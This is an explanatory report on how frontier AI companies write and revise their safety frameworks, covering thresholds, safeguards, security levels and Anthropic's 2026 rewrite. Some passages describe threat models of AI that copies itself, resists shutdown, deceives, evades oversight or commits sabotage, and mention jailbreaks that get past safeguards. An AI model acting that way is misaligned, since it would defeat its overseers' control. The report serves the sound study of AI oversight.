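# Frontier AI company safety frameworks: how they are written, run, reviewed and funded, and whether they change decisions

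## What a frontier AI safety framework is and where the idea came from

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what it will do when a model has them, and who in the company decides. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a country's infrastructure, or escaping its developer's control. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. The practice began as voluntary, but the European Union and California now attach legal duties to it.

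There is no agreed definition of a frontier AI developer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as a company with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, so several companies with a framework fall outside it.

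### How a framework works: the case of a biological weapon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained the idea with an example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and might cause a pandemic with it. Few people have that expertise, but a future language model could make it available to many more by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory procedures in detail. This example is a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a model, and how.

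The company then picks a capability threshold, the level of the dangerous ability at which it needs more protection than it has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for this risk: a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not meet the threshold.

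To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the company runs capability evaluations, which are tests for the dangerous ability. Some are sets of difficult questions on which the model's answers are compared with experts' answers. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt related tasks with the model's help and researchers measure how much better they do than novices without it. All of these tests are proxies, because nobody can run an experiment in which people use the model to attempt the actual harm.

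Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, and METR asked for two in this case. The company must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, by restricting and monitoring use or by training the model to refuse. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that no malicious actor can steal them. It needs both safeguards because a thief could run the model without the company's monitoring and train it to stop refusing.

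This is more than a list of good practices because the company also promises what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. In METR's example, a company that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. A company that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with this ability until its security is good enough. People in the field call such a promise an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place or will hold back. A company with both safeguards in place could keep offering a model good enough at biology to be dangerous, which METR thought would probably also be very useful for medical research.

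METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles on its own. With even a little human support, such a model might be impractical to shut down. Security would have to hold against outside thieves and potentially against the model itself. For a model that could cause human extinction, or hasten the arrival of that capability by automating AI research, METR thought the necessary protections were far beyond what was then achievable. It suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause.

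These commitments depend on the tests. If the tests miss an ability, the company never takes the promised action, and if they produce constant false alarms, the company will be tempted to ignore them. METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of avoiding both problems at once.

### Where the idea came from

In 2023 METR was still ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. ARC Evals developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and together they pitched it to companies. They called the document a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" meant the push to make AI systems more capable than any before. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

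METR pitched the idea to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Some wanted a moratorium on development, while others thought it was too early to worry and wanted to keep building to understand the risks. METR argued that both groups could accept a rule that halted development if tests found dangerous abilities and let it continue otherwise. It said a good policy would name the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe and the protections the company is relying on. The policy would also set out how the company tests, commit it to pausing if protections fall behind, and give outsiders a way to check that it keeps its commitments.

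METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. A month after publication, it edited the page to make clear that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, because readers had worried that people would take them for one. It also recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It therefore allowed that a company might in some scenarios continue scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

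Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put the language models of the day at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no useful help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the safeguards for that level before its models reached ASL-3.

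Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt the same scheme and start a "race to the top", in which companies had to solve safety problems to unlock the next, more powerful model. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement from the same period, says that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect is the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's safety procedures cannot keep up. Anthropic loosened that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

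OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Four more companies joined later.

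The deadline seems to have mattered. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of these documents, and seven companies' first frameworks date from 3 to 17 February 2025, the weeks around the French summit.

### What its originators wanted from it

Karnofsky, who started working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025, has since explained that the main hope was to make companies work on protections early. A company that has publicly said a certain kind of model is unsafe to train without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, because falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. The promise does not have to be unbreakable for this to work. Karnofsky also wanted companies to try out practices that lawmakers could later require, reasoning that a rule is easier to pass when large developers already follow it. He hoped, too, that tying tests to threat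 models would build agreement about whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation was not a core goal.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, made that last claim in February 2026 while defending the rewrite. The 2023 documents partly support it. METR did write about planning protections and about practice for later regulation, and the escape clause was there from the start. But METR also listed readiness to pause among the components of a good policy, and Anthropic advertised its own commitment to do so. People who read the early policies as promises to stop had good reason to, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

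Karnofsky's hope about lawmaking has partly come true. He hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and expected that it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), follows US state bills up to June 2026. The most ambitious bills failed to gain much support, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The states' record so far looks more like the second case.

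### Which companies have a framework

By Zhu's count, twelve companies had published a framework by September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had one by mid-February 2025, and companies have revised their frameworks many times since.

Twelve is also a generous count. METR compared the documents in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them, all except those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. If a safety framework must contain an if-then commitment, only those nine qualify. Only eight of the twelve gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

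Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories are missing from the list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, names six that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two are IBM, which has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirmed in July that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework. It also lists two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, that did not sign at Seoul and have no framework.

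One of these companies, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, so guarding them against theft is pointless, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that one company's safety measures achieve less when others do not adopt comparable ones. For example, a terrorist whom one company's filters turn away can try another company's model.

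### The people outside the companies

Frameworks began as promises companies made about their own conduct, and outside evaluators do much of the work of testing those promises. They examine the models and sometimes the company's own evidence about the models. METR is one such evaluator, and governments run others, including CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Graders work mostly from what companies publish. For SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern the frameworks. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,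 by the watchdog group the Midas Project, draws on the group's public dashboard of changes to company safety policies and breaches of them.

Regulators became involved later. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their frameworks to its AI Office, and California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Philanthropic funders pay for a good part of the evaluators' and graders' work. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Karnofsky has been a founder of that funder, an originator of the idea of safety frameworks, and an employee of the first company to adopt one.

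## Choosing the risks and setting the capability thresholds

A company writing a safety framework starts by listing threat models for catastrophic harm and choosing the ones worth tracking. For each one, it works backwards from the harm to the ability that would make it possible. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them.

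Meta explained more of its reasoning in its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. It started with an outcome, such as people of low or moderate skill obtaining known biological weapons of medium impact. It then listed scenarios that could lead to that outcome, including a small cell that could consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, and asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" each scenario. This method narrows a general fear of bioterrorism to something a tester can check, namely whether the model can get an amateur through the laboratory work.

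### Deciding which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit filter. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
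4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Three abilities meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because the harm did not fit its definition of severe and, in its view, mostly needed societal remedies. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not track as closely. Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so this category presumably failed the requirement that risks be measurable. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources on the same list because it thought the threat models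 were too immature.

A company can apply a filter like this only to dangers that somebody has already described. In its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to search continually for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Under the 2025 version, it reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threat models when METR compared the twelve frameworks. The companies disagree about which other risks to include. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the definition as a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release catches influence operations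 better than testing before release. Meta included large-scale fraud, in which a model runs romance and investment scams from start to finish for much less than criminals now pay. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude that risk, since such scams already exist.

None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, covers cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic had listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more investigation, partly because the same skills help defenders and might not need stronger safeguards. OpenAI takes a different view of the danger. In September 2026 it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, because of its cyber ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

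Part of the disagreement is about how bad an event must be to count. California's SB 53 counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's dollar threshold is hundreds of times higher. Anthropic has in mind something more severe still, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers the legal definitions in a separate document.

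OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses California's lower figures to define harm and covers the four risks named in the EU's code of practice: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For biological weapons, the upper two of its three tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's two thresholds nearly word for word, even though one would expect a much lower bar for harm to produce lower capability thresholds. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive its thresholds very tightly from its definition of harm.

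### Describing the ability

OpenAI sets two levels for each tracked ability. High means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

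Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, has five. Three cover misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other two cover AI research. A model crosses one of these if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It crosses the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

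In the same version, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade oversight and to work out the circumstances in which it is running. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons, so Google is using the distinction.

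Anthropic's four thresholds are:

- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons: a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model that can stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to design a new one.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
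- Automated research in key domains: a model that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as ability. A model that falls below the threshold as a public chatbot could exceed it as an agent that helps train its own successor, the case Anthropic thinks most likely in the near term. A company that copies this approach has to track where it uses its models, because test scores alone can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

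Microsoft and Amazon chose simpler schemes. In the frameworks METR compared, Microsoft rated each capability low, medium, high or critical, and Amazon set a single threshold for each risk.

### Where each company draws the line on biological weapons

The thresholds for biological weapons differ in whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and what the testers compare it with. The Microsoft, Amazon and Meta entries below are based on METR's quotations from December 2025.

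| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What they could then do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or the model, linked to equipment, makes a threat by itself | None |
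| Anthropic, non-novel | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | None |
| Anthropic, novel | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
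| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science education, or a PhD-level expert | A known weapon for the first, a new one for the second | None |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and use a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Meta, first outcome | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Acquire known weapons of medium impact | What the model uniquely enables |

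Suppose a model could guide a chemistry graduate through making a known poison that might kill a few dozen people. On the wording alone, this model would cross OpenAI's High threshold and Microsoft's. It would not cross Anthropic's, which requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It seems to fit Google's tracked level.

Now suppose the model can't help a graduate but can help an experienced virologist design a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI would count that as Critical. Amazon's threshold would not apply, because it covers only help to non-experts. Anthropic would ask whether a well-funded team could now do everything from design to release without recruiting one of the few hundred people in the world who could otherwise do it.

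The choice of baseline matters more as models spread. If a rival releases a free model that gives the same help, a company that uses a 2021 baseline gets the same result as before. Amazon measured against whatever else was publicly available, so such a release could put Amazon's model back under the threshold even if the model hadn't changed. That approach is defensible, because the second model adds less danger than the first did. But it also makes the threshold harder to cross each year.

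The labels are also unreliable. The person OpenAI calls a novice is close to the one Microsoft called medium-skilled, so comparing frameworks requires reading the definitions.

xAI did something else altogether. Its test for release was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a set of questions it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. That is admirably easy to check, but it measures whether the model refuses and not what the model knows. A model with expert knowledge and good manners would pass, and would be just as dangerous in the hands of a thief who trained the refusals away.

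### The automated research threshold

Of Anthropic's four thresholds, the one for automated research is the most heavily quantified and has been the hardest for the company to define. In principle it covers several fields, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. Current models are well suited to that field, it is easier to assess than others, and accelerating it could quickly bring on all the other threats.

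A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean double the previous rate. In that case, automation must plausibly be a major cause of the speedup, not just more staff or chips, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

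Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate squares a year's gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year trains with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit of it. Together, these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power with the old methods. At double the rate, the company would make two normal years' progress in one, worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 normal years' progress.

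This is why it is not enough for AI tools to double every researcher's productivity. Even if algorithms then improved twice as fast, which is a generous assumption, the company would still buy chips at the old pace.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1.5 |
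| Three times as fast | 3 | 27 | 81 | 2 |

On these numbers, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive to achieve that, because they also need computing power for experiments, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast may just wait longer for results. Anthropic says more generally that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

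OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, by contrast, is based on productivity. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the two tests for Critical is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI would have to make a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

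The order is different for cost. Microsoft's top level required a model to automate AI research for a fraction of what human labour costs, and Google's requires it to do so at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's allows five times the cost. If full automation starts out expensive and becomes cheaper, Anthropic's threshold will be met first.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, version 3.1 changed how the company would decide whether a model had met the threshold. Anthropic described that version as mostly clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to the definition.

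In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to 3-fold a year because the easy ideas had run out, and AI tools bring it back up to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, fitting two years' worth into one, but the company is moving no faster than before. To count, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

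Its reasoning is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. That is defensible, but AI could then be responsible for half of all progress without triggering the acceleration test. Detecting this would depend on the test of whether models could replace the research staff.

### How thresholds go wrong

Most of these definitions depend on the words "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially". If 15% of novices in an uplift trial completed a laboratory task unaided and 30% completed it with the model, two honest testers could disagree about whether that was meaningful assistance. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests, so readers must look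 for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model.

The companies have a reason for keeping their thresholds vague. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds allow useful flexibility while these risks are still poorly understood. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, because predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, but concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

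OpenAI has partly avoided the problem by acting on doubt. When early tests of Astra came back in August 2026, it tightened security before establishing that the model met the definition of the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the reason as "we cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI took more than three weeks to conclude that Astra had reached it, and a company that waited for certainty would have spent those weeks developing the model under the old precautions.

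Other thresholds are clear but give warning too late. OpenAI calls its threshold, a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months", a "lagging indicator". If that means three months, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it can confirm the speed-up. It therefore has an alternative test, a research agent better than any human scientist, which could give earlier warning. Google's acceleration level has the same weakness, since a model reaches it only once its use has already sped up progress. For each critical level, Google also sets a slightly lower alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Whether the alert comes early enough depends on a guess about how fast models will improve in the meantime, and Google allows for adjusting the alert threshold if progress quickens.

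The failure that most worries outsiders is revision. A company can avoid crossing a threshold by moving it, and several definitions have become less demanding as models improved:

- In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, which would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically, into a checkpoint that triggers more testing.
- In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, and the replacement test concerns the whole research staff.
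- In September 2025 Google had two illustrative critical levels for models that might undermine human control. In version 3.1 it has one tracked level for stealth and situational awareness in their place.

OpenAI also removed its Low and Medium levels in 2025, saying they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong critique, grants that every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous a model was. Google seems to have adopted a similar view a year later, when it added its tracked levels.

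The developers reply that the early definitions were guesses. Anthropic says it chose the replication threshold to have some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats, and later concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. This is believable, because the same revision also added the first threshold for AI research, and the next one added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. But a company that found its thresholds inconvenient could give the same explanation. Outsiders can check the date of a change and the stated reason, but usually not whether a model's test results prompted it.

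A company can also revise its framework too late. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which came out eleven days after the first warning about Astra. The EU's code also requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document has the same definition as Critical, which Astra has met, so OpenAI appears to need a fourth tier.

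## Deciding what a company must do when a threshold is crossed

After setting its thresholds, a company has to complete the if-then commitment by deciding what it will do when a model crosses one. It can name the safeguards in advance or ask for an argument that the model is safe. It also has to decide how capable an attacker its security must stop from stealing the model, and whether it will hold back if its rivals do not. Anthropic has changed its answer to each of these questions since 2023.

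### A list of safeguards or an argument for safety

Anthropic's first policy relied on lists. Each AI Safety Level came with specific controls on how people could use a model and who could reach its weights. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3, without binding itself to the details. Against misuse, it planned four layers:

- access controls, with vetting of customers who needed looser restrictions
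- classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around the safeguards

It planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to authorize access and by planting fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

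With a list like this, staff know what to build and an auditor can check whether they have built it. But lists go out of date, and people can end up following the rule at the expense of its purpose. One round of Anthropic's tests ran three days past the deadline in its first policy. Anthropic said the extra time improved the tests, but it still had to record a shortfall. The October 2024 revision therefore described what the ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve and prescribed fewer of the details.

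Lists are hardest to write for models that do not exist yet. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Its current policy has no list for any future level, because Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic uses the term ASL only for protections it already has.

The alternative is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Anthropic now similarly recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known biological weapons, those people are individuals and small teams. For automated research, they include the developer's own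 staff and chief executive, as well as teams backed by the strongest states.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misaligned models. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Four kinds of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic thinks each one makes such a misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent of each other. If models often recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic lists as a possible weakness, more than one of the four could fail for the same reason, and a reader could not find that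 weak point in a list of controls.

Anthropic would like third parties, preferably under regulation, to decide which developers must make such an argument and which arguments are good enough. No well-established body does this yet, so Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision.

Requiring a company to argue that its model is safe also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic says its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It cannot show that the risk is high either, partly because stronger models are available by the time a long laboratory trial ends. In this position, a company that acts only on proof of danger would do nothing, while one that has to argue for safety would add protections, as Anthropic did.

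OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply safety cases to training. A safety case made just before release comes too late for a model that could do damage inside the company or be stolen before launch.

A framework can use both approaches. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for known chemical and biological weapons, where it has learned what works. It asks for arguments in areas where it hasn't learned what works.

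### How strong security must be

Companies often describe their security using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels (SLs), each set by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | Resources of such an attacker, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
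| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

In its 2023 example, METR asked for security that no malicious actor could defeat. That would take at least RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5), which RAND called "currently not possible" and thought would probably require help from national security agencies. A company writing a framework today therefore has to decide which thieves its security will not stop.

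How much security a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a model that helps amateurs make known weapons is most dangerous if many people can use it without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak anyone can copy than through theft. Even if this reasoning was sound, Anthropic weakened the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

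A state has much more to gain from a model that can automate research or help design a new weapon. Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for both kinds of model. It adds that regulation could lower the security each company needs, because companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to protect their weights from each other.

Google attaches RAND security levels to its thresholds. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it recommended SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It has since raised the SL2 recommendation to what it calls level 2+.

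A demanding standard can also distort priorities. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected ordinary security work as a result. The standard also described a goal instead of listing controls, so staff disagreed about whether it was supposed to stop a skilled colleague with authorized access.

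### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic earlier described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund quote this description in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research group. The views in the post are their own, not the group's.

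A footnote in the policy allowed an exception to this commitment. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version required much less. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, and it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

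From October 2024, Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards depended on what rivals did. But in its summary of that revision, Anthropic said it was "maintaining" the commitment and did not mention the broader exception.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company paused while the others carried on, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

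Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

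Instead, it separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take. The table follows the current version, 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument covering individuals and small teams |
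| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | A strong argument covering well-funded teams; security around SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
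| Automated research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats; systematic alignment tests | A strong argument covering state-backed teams, insiders and the models themselves; security around SL4 |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misaligned AI, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. It could therefore carry out its whole plan and still develop a model that automates AI research without having the security it believes such a model needs.

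Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

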